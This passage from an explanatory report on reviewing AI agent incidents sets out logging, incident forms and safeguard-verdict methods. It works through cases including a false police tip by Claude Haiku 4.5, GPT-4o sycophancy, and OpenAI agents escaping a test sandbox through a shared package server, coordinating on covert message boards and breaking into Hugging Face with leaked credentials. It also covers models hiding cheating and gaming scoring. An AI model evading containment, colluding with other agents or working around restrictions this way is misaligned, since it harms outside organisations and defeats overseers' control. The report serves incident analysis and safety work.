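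System documentation covers the exact version, the settings and a history of changes to the model and the code around it. For Copilot, it would include the design of the defences and of Microsoft's later fix. Investigators may also need access to the same version of the system to reproduce serious events.

Information about tools covers which tools the agent could use, what permissions it had and how it got them, as well as each tool's state before, during and after the event and any errors. Some of this may be on a user's own machine. Ezell and colleagues suggest asking users to share it voluntarily, as many software companies do after a crash.

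Some of the evidence is in the logs of the receiving system. In the invented record, the agent's log would show an email sent normally. The mail server's rejection notice is the only evidence that the data did not arrive. An operator should therefore keep logs from the databases, mail servers and other systems its agents use, and ask outside organisations for their logs when an event reaches them.

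These logs are hard to match when they are stored in many places. Workshop participants described this problem to Rao and colleagues, who also found it in the literature. Matching is much easier if each action has a reference number that appears in both the agent's log and the receiving system's log. Within one company, this only requires configuring the systems, but Rao and colleagues note that no standard yet exists for identifying agents.

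How long to keep logs is a compromise between cost, privacy and the time it takes to notice a problem. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that the operator can extend for an investigation, with longer periods for agents that handle money or other sensitive tasks. They cite Anthropic's 2025 policy as an example, which kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and up to two years after detecting a violation. Thirty days can be too short. Anthropic detected the fabricated police tip after 72 days, six weeks after an operator with a 30-day limit would have deleted the log.

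Extending storage only after detection also skews the evidence, because the developer then deletes records of the failures nobody noticed, which are the ones an analyst most needs to find. Keeping a random sample of unflagged sessions for longer would reduce this bias and help estimate what the monitors miss. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default, so it may be impossible to investigate their sessions later.

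Longer storage raises the risk to privacy. Rao and colleagues point out that removing names isn't enough, because a third party may be able to identify a user from timestamps and details of the activity. Sidhu and colleagues recommend collecting only the necessary data, replacing names with codes and documenting who receives the data and for how long. They acknowledge that removing detail can make an event harder to trace. To ease this conflict, the incident record can leave out conversations and hold the safeguard fields and a reference to a restricted log. Staff can then keep the record for years after the raw text has expired.

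Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the logs. Sidhu and colleagues recommend formats that make unauthorised changes detectable, limits on who can open the logs, and a record of who has opened them. A common technique is to include in each entry a code calculated from the previous entry, so that changing an old entry causes a mismatch in the next. The operator should also store the logs where the agent's credentials don't give it access. Otherwise the agent could delete evidence of its own mistake, even accidentally, while clearing disk space.

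### Adapting the published forms

Three published forms could save an operator some of this work, but each needs additions before it can support judgements about safeguards.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's version. It takes 88 possible criteria from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's own monitor, and reduces them to 29. Seven are mandatory, including a description of the incident. To qualify, a criterion had to appear in at least three of the four sources or supply an essential detail that the recurring criteria did not cover. The database and the monitor both lack a safeguard field, so such a field could have qualified only as an essential detail.

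One of the 29 criteria partly covers safeguards. It lets people from the organisation that built or deployed the system describe what they did to stop, prevent or reduce risks, according to *OECD publishes paper on AI incident reporting*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. An answer could mix safeguards that were running at the time with repairs made later, without giving the status of each. Perset and colleagues accept that policymakers may want further guidelines for collecting information about causes and mitigations from organisations with privileged access.

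The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) designed its incident report components for mandatory reporting, but also wants them to inform voluntary reports. Sidhu and colleagues summarise the components as the type of incident, the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context. They cover near misses as well as incidents, which makes them a better starting point than a form limited to harm. The technical data include the documents that developers publish about their models and datasets. These documents describe a system in general, so they can't show whether a particular filter was on during the event. The summary lists no field for whether a filter was on or for what stopped the event.

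The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose is the closest to the record above. It has fields for the model version and the start, detection and submission dates, and it links an initial report to later corrections. A single optional free-text box covers both safeguards and the system's known limitations. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that incident reports could show whether models without certain safeguards are involved in a disproportionate share of harm, but an analyst would have to extract the safeguard information from whatever reporters chose to write.

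The template also has no field for who or what detected the event, no label for near misses and no place to say what stopped them. The wholesaler's email would be awkward to enter because the template requires a type of harm and none occurred. An operator could use the template for the general details, add "none" to the harm types and attach the safeguard table. It could then submit a first version on the day of detection, with several fields marked unknown, and fill them in as the mail server and filter logs arrive.

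## Tracing one event to the safeguards involved

The wholesaler's record shows that the output filter failed because it ignored attachments, but not why it ignored them or whether a better filter would have changed the outcome. A root-cause review is meant to answer both questions, and it should end with a verdict on every safeguard that could have acted.

### From timeline to verdict

Reviewers begin by building a timeline from the logs. It should start at the last change to the model, permissions or settings that could have contributed to the harmful action, and run until somebody contained the event. Clocks on separate systems often differ, so reviewers may have to align them using an action that appears in two logs.

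Reviewers then list every safeguard that should have acted by going through the timeline and asking what should have prevented, detected or limited each step. The logs alone will give too short a list, because a safeguard that nobody built leaves no trace. Sidhu and colleagues point to organisational records that help, such as documented safeguards, the assumptions behind risk assessments, and the routes for approving or escalating decisions.

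Each safeguard on the list gets one of six verdicts. Four (absent, off, failed and effective) come straight from the fields in the incident record, although a safeguard also counts as absent if it didn't cover this kind of action. A review adds "bypassed", for a safeguard that was running but that the action went around, and "late", for one that worked too long after the event to do all it should have.

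Safeguards behind the one that stopped the event are not rated, because they never had to act. Safeguards that failed, acted late or worked were all needed, so the event is included when calculating their failure rates.

For every verdict except "effective", reviewers ask why, and keep asking until they reach something the organisation can change. Suppose the wholesaler's filter ignored attachments because its designers built it for a chatbot that couldn't send any. Nobody revisited it when the company gave the agent an email account, because nobody was responsible for rechecking safeguards after the agent gained a new tool. That lack of responsibility may also explain why the agent had no limit on its access to customer records.

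Finally, reviewers ask of each safeguard what would have happened if it had worked while everything else stayed the same. An access limit would have kept the customer file out of the agent's reach. The monitor could only have raised an alert, possibly after the email had gone. Reviewers should also ask what would have happened if whatever stopped the event had failed. If the mail server had accepted the file, one customer would have received everyone else's details.

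### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a report on its models' unintended behaviour on outside websites. One case in the report is small enough to review in full.

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, it submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The page had described no suspect, as Search Engine Journal notes in its account of the report. The police website flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the staff who review tips. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after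 the model sent it.

| Safeguard | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model's training | Failed | The model invented a sighting and sent it to a real police force |
| Instructions for the test | Absent | They barred logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions, but not submitting a form |
| Limit on live internet access | Absent | The test ran on real web pages |
| Automated check on the agent's actions | Probably absent | Anthropic describes such a check among its later changes |
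| Anthropic's review of transcripts | Late | It took 72 days to find the tip |
| Police spam filter | Effective | It kept the tip from the reviewing staff |
| Review by police staff | None | Nothing called on it |

An instruction against submitting forms might have prevented the tip, but Anthropic could not have relied on it. In another evaluation in the same report, the same model was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Cutting off the live internet would have prevented the tip whatever the model did. Faster transcript review would have come too late to prevent the tip, but it could have ended the test in July, before the model visited more pages.

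If the spam filter had missed the tip, police staff would have had to decide whether to spend time on a vague sighting from someone who left the name and contact fields blank. The police did not explain why their system flagged the tip. If the blank fields triggered the filter, a tip with an invented name could have got through.

### Barriers, fault trees and control structures

The table is a simple form of barrier analysis. Analysts name a hazard, the people or things it could harm, and the barriers that should have kept the two apart, and then judge each barrier. The method is quick and exposes missing safeguards, so it suits an operator with many near misses to review. It is weaker at showing what the barriers have in common. For example, the instructions and the open internet connection are in separate rows, but both may reflect the same assumption that a test can't affect anybody if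 it only makes up example tasks.

A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome and works backwards through the combinations of faults that could produce it. Suppose the outcome is that a false tip reaches a detective. For that to happen, the model must invent a tip (T), the test must have access to the live site (L), the spam filter must pass the tip (S), and the reviewing staff must pass it too (R). In addition, either the instructions must permit the submission (P) or the model must disregard them (D):

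Outcome = T and L and S and R and (P or D)

Two combinations of faults are each just enough to produce the outcome: T, L, S, R and P, or T, L, S, R and D. Engineers call these minimal cut sets. Rewriting the instructions removes P, but the combination with D can still produce the outcome. Cutting off the live internet removes L, which both combinations require. If analysts can estimate the probability of each fault, they can also calculate the probability of the outcome, as long as they allow for faults that tend to occur together.

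A fault tree contains only the faults its creators thought of. It also handles time poorly. This tree leaves out the 72 days before anyone noticed the tip, because that delay came after the outcome the tree describes.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that treating an accident as a chain of failures misleads investigators. The choice of where the chain starts is arbitrary, and investigators often stop when they reach a familiar cause or a person to blame. Leveson also warns that safeguards that look independent may decay for the same reason. At the Bhopal chemical plant in 1984, several protective systems were out of service or inadequate on the same night. This was less of a coincidence than it seems, because management decisions lay behind all of these failures.

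Some accidents involve no failed component. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software treated a signal from the unfolding landing legs as touchdown and shut off the engines. The legs and the software both worked as specified. The false tip also involved no failed component. The model broke none of its written instructions, the test visited random pages as planned, and the police form accepted an anonymous submission, as a tip line should.

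Leveson's alternative is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. Each level of an organisation directs the level below and needs feedback from it, and accidents happen when the direction or the feedback is inadequate. CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the review procedure that follows from this model. Leveson's *CAST Handbook* (2019) divides it into five parts:

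1. Gather the facts and define the hazard.
2. Map who or what controls each part of the system.
3. Examine each controller's role in the event and why its actions seemed reasonable at the time.
4. Look for flaws that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual change.
5. Write recommendations and follow them up.

For the police tip, the map would run from Anthropic's managers through the team in charge of the test, the test software and the model to the police website. Reviewers would ask who was responsible for the test's effects on other people's websites, what the team believed the model was doing there, and why no feedback corrected that belief for ten weeks. Reviewers using barrier analysis can raise the same questions, but only if they think to ask them.

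CAST takes longer than a barrier table and requires interviews with people at several levels, including managers who may be reluctant. It also produces no probabilities. Defenders of the older models argue that those models are less simple than Leveson suggests, since Reason's latent conditions already include management decisions made years before an accident. To test the dispute, Underwood and Waterson (2014), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, analysed a train derailment at Grayrigg in England with STAMP, with AcciMap and with a model based on Reason's. All three took account of the wider system. STAMP reflected systems theory most clearly, while the other two gave more concise results, and Underwood and Waterson concluded that Reason's model was still usable.

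That comparison covers only one accident, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the method matters less than whether reviewers look beyond the last failure. An operator could reasonably complete a barrier table for every near miss and use CAST only for serious events and recurring verdicts.

### Explaining what the agent did

None of these methods was designed to explain why a language model chose a particular action. For that part of the review, Ezell and colleagues offer a framework that sorts causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

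System factors stay the same from one use to the next, so a single fault in one of them can cause a whole class of incidents. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its users and tools). In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

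Contextual factors come from the task, the tools available and the information the agent receives. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-support agent that usually looks up a person's orders before giving advice. When the order system limits the agent's requests, the agent gives generic advice instead, although the model has not changed.

Cognitive errors are the closest to the event. An agent may overlook an input, misunderstand it, choose a bad plan or carry out a good one badly. Ezell and colleagues use these labels for visible flaws in behaviour and don't assume that a model thinks like a person.

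The other cases in Anthropic's October report show how the categories combine. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, in which a model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task. Models exploited a flaw in a university's server, submitted real forms, reached public data that normally costs money, and got around limits on their own web tools. Many cases began with an unclear or impossible task, which is a contextual factor. Training environments that encourage models to get around restrictions are a system factor, and Anthropic is fixing or removing them. The model that expected another confirmation page had misunderstood what the button would do.

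In one case, an unreleased research model submitted a real government form, either because the practice copy failed to load or because the model had accidentally closed it. A failure to load is a problem with the tools and calls for a test that stops when the practice copy is missing, while accidentally closing the page is an error in carrying out an action. Reviewers could tell which happened only from a record of the browser's state, so they need detailed logs.

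Ezell and colleagues match evidence to causes in the same way. System prompts and change logs help identify system factors, while user prompts and web content help identify contextual ones. The model's written reasoning and actions are relevant to all three categories. The boundaries are not strict, and they advise using whichever category leads to a useful correction. When hostile text on a web page hijacks an agent, for example, the developer can improve the filter on incoming text (a system factor) or block the agent from known malicious sites (a contextual one). The framework helps reviewers answer the "why" questions, but they still need the list of verdicts to know which safeguards to ask about.

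### Two reviews of released products

The same approach works for faults in products that millions of people use, where the safeguards include the checks a developer runs before release. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a review of such a fault in 2025.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports mixed results from the release checks. The standard automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on release measured sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive.

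By the verdicts above, an evaluation for sycophancy was absent and the user trial failed. The expert testers noticed that something was wrong but did not identify it as sycophancy. The weakest point was the decision rule, which gave numbers priority over the testers' judgement. A review that recorded only "testing failed" might have recommended more testers, which would have helped little while managers could still overrule them.

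OpenAI also found a likely cause in training, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Ezell and colleagues quote OpenAI's observation that changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. Checking each change separately would not have caught a problem that arose only from the combination.

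Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers three infrastructure faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, then rose to 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic. The second occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was an error in the software that helps select each next word.

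Anthropic's release checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and an initial release to a small group. The benchmarks did not capture the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. User complaints revealed the problem, but the company had no clear way to connect them to recent changes, and the overlapping faults produced a confusing mixture of symptoms. Privacy rules, which are themselves a safeguard, also made the investigation harder by limiting engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults appeared.

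User feedback thus helped Anthropic but misled OpenAI. People complain about garbled text, but they may reward flattery, so the value of user feedback as a release check depends on whether users dislike the fault.

### Errors that reviewers make

The two companies reviewed their own products, and so did Anthropic in October. Internal reviewers have the best evidence, but they also have reasons to settle on a convenient explanation.

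The most common error is to stop at one cause. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three break-ins during misconfigured tests, and a fourth case came to light later. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the events a problem in the evaluation supply chain, meaning the companies that build and run tests for developers, rather than four separate failures by models. In its follow-up, Anthropic also criticised the models for recklessness and for "biased reasoning", meaning that they read the evidence in whatever way justified their actions.

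These explanations are compatible, and each calls for a different fix. Better isolation would have prevented the break-ins, but the models might behave the same way in a customer's network, where they need internet access to do their work. The fourth case adds another cause. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible, tried eight times to exit without success, and went on to attack an outside machine. A working way to end the task might have prevented the attack even with the internet connection open.

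Hindsight distorts reviews as well, because a known outcome looks more predictable than it was. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the treatment in 21 cases. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points.

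In July, the instructions behind the police tip might have seemed thorough because they barred logins, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions. They look careless now that everyone knows what they omitted. Reviewers can reduce this hindsight bias by writing down what staff knew at each point before discussing the outcome. They should also watch for the opposite effect in near misses, where a harmless outcome can make a poor safeguard look acceptable.

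Another error is to assume that a model's stated reasoning explains what it did. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, rearranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and gave plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. Training can make the problem worse, as in research cited by Ezell and colleagues, where penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour.

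Asking a model afterwards is no more reliable. When Anthropic questioned the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 about its attack, the model described the machine as a target built for the exercise in 79% of its answers, and as a real machine that was still part of the exercise in the other 21%. During the attack, the model had considered in about 1% of its reasoning passages that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party, but none of its later answers called that likely. Anthropic's view that Claude Haiku 4.5 was producing example content rather than trying to deceive the police also rests on a transcript. That view is a reasonable hypothesis, and Anthropic has said it may change with further analysis.

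Reviewers can test such hypotheses by running the event again with one thing changed, but many runs can't be reproduced. Websites change, developers retire models, and a model may respond differently to the same prompt. In an extreme case in 2025, the fault in word selection that Anthropic's engineers were investigating came and went depending on whether their debugging tools were on. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the exact model version and the settings that control randomness.

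Even with those records, a few replays prove little. If an agent repeats a harmful action in 1% of runs, ten replays have a 90% chance of never showing that action. Reviewers would need about 300 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Outsiders can rarely attempt a replay. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, examined 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that 24% of the disclosures gave the full root cause and 12% named the exact model and version. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a collection of reports on agents' activity on the public internet, includes a case from October 2026 in which both the model and its operator are unknown.

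### What a second account adds

A second organisation's account can correct some of these errors because it draws on different evidence. In October 2026, Trajectory Labs' test agents targeted Epoch AI's website, and both organisations published reports on the events the following month.

*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an incident in which Trajectory gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch's live site for benchmark answers that did not exist. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy, but they recognised it as a copy and twice returned to the live site. Trajectory also disclosed that there was a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

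Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events and reports that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory could explain the instructions and the staffing, but Epoch was in a better position to establish what had happened on its own servers. A reviewer with both accounts can give verdicts that neither would support alone:

| Safeguard | Verdict | Main source |
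|---|---|---|
| Redirection to a local copy | Bypassed | Trajectory |
| Supervision during the manager's leave | Absent or inadequate | Trajectory |
| Protection of Epoch's private data | No breach, though the agents may not have tested it | Epoch |

In Anthropic's case, the Philadelphia police similarly disclosed that their system had flagged the tip as spam. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes their account of what Anthropic had told them and when. Anthropic said that its cases had minimal real-world impact, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the damage done, while the police were also concerned about how long a false statement could have remained in their system without anyone knowing its origin.

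Preparing evidence for an outsider can improve a company's own review. Before its July disclosure, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases where a model might have reached the internet. The search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts contained the fourth incident.

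Two accounts can still miss the same facts, and both Epoch and Trajectory had reputations to protect. Neely argues that each had to be candid because it knew the other would publish. That pressure is absent when the affected organisation never learns that an agent visited. Epoch has proposed that evaluators obtain informed consent before a test, monitor it actively and report fully afterwards. Asking for consent would also let a website's owner know which logs to keep.

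## A worked case: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best-documented AI incident of 2026 happened in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside researchers have all published accounts, so a reviewer can check them against each other. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

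### What OpenAI relied on

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that its products use to block dangerous cybersecurity work and relied on containment instead. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct connection to the internet. Agents got software through an internal package server, which fetched it from outside.

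All the agents shared this server. OpenAI used it so that the agents would not need an internet connection. The server itself had one, however, so a flaw in it could let every agent reach the internet.

Many of the tasks gave agents a reason to look for one. OpenAI's version of the test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

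*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

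### Two months of warnings

The break-in followed a series of smaller events on the same package server. Each had already exposed a weakness that mattered in July:

| Date | Event | Weakness exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed | Model training: the agent did not stop at the barrier |
| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving one another notes on the server | Separation between agents |
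| 26 May | Agents reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw disallowed internet access and messages between agents | Network isolation and escalation |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop | Response to alerts |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents crashed the server. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it, and made partial fixes | Access limits and monitoring |

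Compared with the harm to Hugging Face, these events were near misses. Most were also incidents, because agents had crossed limits that OpenAI had set. On 26 May, for example, agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used them to create files on Hugging Face's site. This activity came from an unrelated research project, and OpenAI found no evidence linking it to the July break-in.

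The agents could leave the notes of 12 May without exploiting a security flaw, because OpenAI had given them all the same credential for the package server, and that credential let them write files as well as install software. The notes grew into a message board where agents asked for missing files and shared what they had found. OpenAI later traced the first unexpected file on the server to 20 April, three weeks before the first note.

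OpenAI's report does not identify the team that noticed the disallowed internet access in May, or whom the team told. The research model was still in training while agents had access to the message board and the internet. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for contacting one another through improvised channels, and thinks this probably made the July message board a more obvious idea. An earlier response might therefore have prevented the model from learning the behaviour, as well as closing the route it used.

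On 27 June the monitoring tool worked, and the responders correctly concluded that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the wider network. The failure was the advice to let the run continue, so a more sensitive alarm would not have helped. OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. One possible explanation is that people expect a test of hacking ability to set off security alarms, so a real breach looks like a normal result.

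Agents gained administrator control of the server on 26 June. OpenAI discovered this by luck on 5 July, because the agents' activity had overloaded the server and crashed it.

OpenAI then took the server offline, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flawed functions and restricted what agents could ask the server to do. A rebuilt server was running on 6 July. The fixes stopped the kinds of attempts OpenAI had anticipated, and the new server rejected three early requests for outside addresses. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents had been communicating with one another, or why it mattered.

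OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC. An agent reached the internet again roughly three hours later, at 00:06, and by that afternoon agents had a new message board.

### The break-in and its discovery

On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent went through the package server instead. The next day another agent found 14 working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, again in a public place, and posted them on the message board.

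On Saturday 11 July, the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's production systems. Within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure. They eventually ran code on 41 of the company's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July, including 7,677 on 11 July.

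Hugging Face noticed the break-in by using a language model to sort security alerts, and cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous AI system of unknown origin. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, almost eight days after the first commands on Hugging Face's systems. The actions that triggered it targeted OpenAI's own infrastructure and had played no part in the break-in. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned the company, which replied that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI realised only then that its agents were probably responsible. It made the incident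 public on 21 July.

The discovery therefore depended on the agents setting off an alarm by doing something else. If they had left OpenAI's infrastructure alone on 19 July, the company might still have believed that it was only a customer of the victim.

It is also unclear how much Hugging Face contributed to ending the break-in. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. All eleven agents they identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that morning. The researchers suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was, and OpenAI's report does not explain it. Hugging Face removed the remaining agents after activity had already fallen sharply.

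### A verdict on each safeguard

The method used for the false police tip gives the following results for July:

| Safeguard | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Bypassed | It blocked a direct connection on 9 July, but agents got out through the package server |
| Separate credentials for each agent | Absent | All agents shared one credential until early July. After OpenAI withdrew it, they could still see and contact one another on the rebuilt server |
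| Alerting | Late | The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended |
| Escalation to those responsible | Failed or absent | A team saw disallowed internet access in May, but leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July |
| Decision to restart | Failed | OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were online again within hours |
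| Production filters | Off | OpenAI had disabled them by design |
| Hugging Face's own defences | Late | The company detected the agents and locked them out, but only after they had taken credentials and private code |

OpenAI has not described what its rules on escalation required, so it is unclear whether the safeguard was absent or staff failed to follow it. OpenAI had a response plan for AI safety incidents, but it is only now adding a procedure for models that act against their developers' intentions, and it notes that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. OpenAI needed a new rule if the old plan didn't cover messages between agents, but a new rule might make no difference if the plan did cover them and staff didn't follow it.

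Several of these safeguards would not have been enough even if they had worked. Withdrawing the shared credential did not stop agents from setting up a second message board about a day after testing resumed. A faster alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and on 27 June they did not. An isolated package server, however, would have contained the agents no matter what they tried. Keeping the test closed until OpenAI understood the earlier messages would at least have prevented the break-in that July.

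Hugging Face's defences gave mixed results. The agents got in through its systems for processing uploaded datasets and then obtained administrator-level access. But the company's permissions confined one GPT-5.6 Sol agent to the worker it had broken into, and the company found no tampering with the public models and software that its users download. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that it responded more slowly because the attack came at a weekend.

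The agents ran commands in an online sandbox that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open without a login. Modal told OpenAI that the agents had not broken the barriers between that customer and the rest of its platform. The customer was responsible for the missing login, while the barriers that held were Modal's.

The table omits the models' own training, which also failed. Of the 533 agents active on the message board before the attack, more than 90% soon joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help other agents. The agents did not decide independently, because each could see many others already taking part. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar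 incidents as agents become more capable.

### Would the production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. That would mean the break-in was a failure of the test environment and not of anything customers use. The evidence concerns filters, instructions to the model and automatic review of its actions.

OpenAI reports that its filters would have flagged the models' output on high-risk ExploitGym tasks. This is plausible but unsurprising, because those tasks involve attacking software and the filters are designed to block such requests. The result is less reassuring about an agent that begins with harmless work. The agent that tried to get online on 8 May was completing a spreadsheet, so a filter would have had to detect the danger from its later commands.

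To evaluate the instructions, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the system prompt and scaffolding of a commercial product. OpenAI's report identifies the product as Codex, the company's coding agent, in one passage and as ChatGPT in another. The report doesn't give the original rate or the number of runs, so readers can't calculate how many attacks would remain.

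Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough for a test of this size. If it had applied to the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have attacked. A single agent found the 14 credentials that others then used.

OpenAI also does not say which model it tested. It had shut down the research model's runs by 23 July and stopped all use of the model on 25 July, so any later experiments must have used a different one. If OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, customers would learn something about a product they can buy, but not whether the same instructions would have restrained the model behind most of the attack.

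The auto-review feature uses another model to check actions that need extra permissions. OpenAI ran it on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company checked. OpenAI does not report how many runs it checked, the exact share of dangerous actions flagged, or how many harmless actions auto-review also flagged. Flagging an action doesn't always stop it, because auto-review sometimes asks the user to decide, and users tend to approve such requests. OpenAI recommends the feature to customers, which implies that some of them don't have it switched on.

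Another weakness of replaying old records is that blocking an action would have changed everything the agent did next, and these agents were unusually persistent. A replay can show that the reviewer would have recognised the recorded action, but not whether it would have recognised the agent's next attempt.

Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of these results. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI not to assess its safeguards, and did not see its report before publication. They think the filters would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this. The security company CrowdStrike also advised OpenAI. In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) said CrowdStrike's role was to check the company's understanding of what the agents had done. That description does not cover what a disabled filter would have done if it had been on.

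OpenAI also estimates that its new system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made this estimate, too, after it knew what to look for. The alert would have prevented harm only if staff had responded differently than they did on 27 June, and OpenAI has since tightened its rules on when staff should pause a test.

The claim about production safeguards is therefore a credible prediction that they would have caught some of the activity, but it is not evidence that they would have stopped the break-in.

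### Where the accounts differ

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They identified about 1,200 agents that used the board. METR accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, a benefit the researchers value at about $400,000.

OpenAI chose the period the review covered, agreed on the questions with the researchers, and could remove non-public information from their report. The period ran from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the events of 19 July. Almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The review also did not cover how effective the safeguards were or how well OpenAI responded, so it does not test most of the verdicts in the table above.

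The researchers also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They report that the model made errors, often accepted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and may have misled the researchers without their noticing.

The accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to find the test's solutions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's similar conclusion that the agents expected it to host reference solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, because they wrongly believed it would detect an answer obtained by cheating. This difference affects the choice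 of repair, since keeping solutions off the internet would remove the motive OpenAI describes but not the one the outside researchers found.

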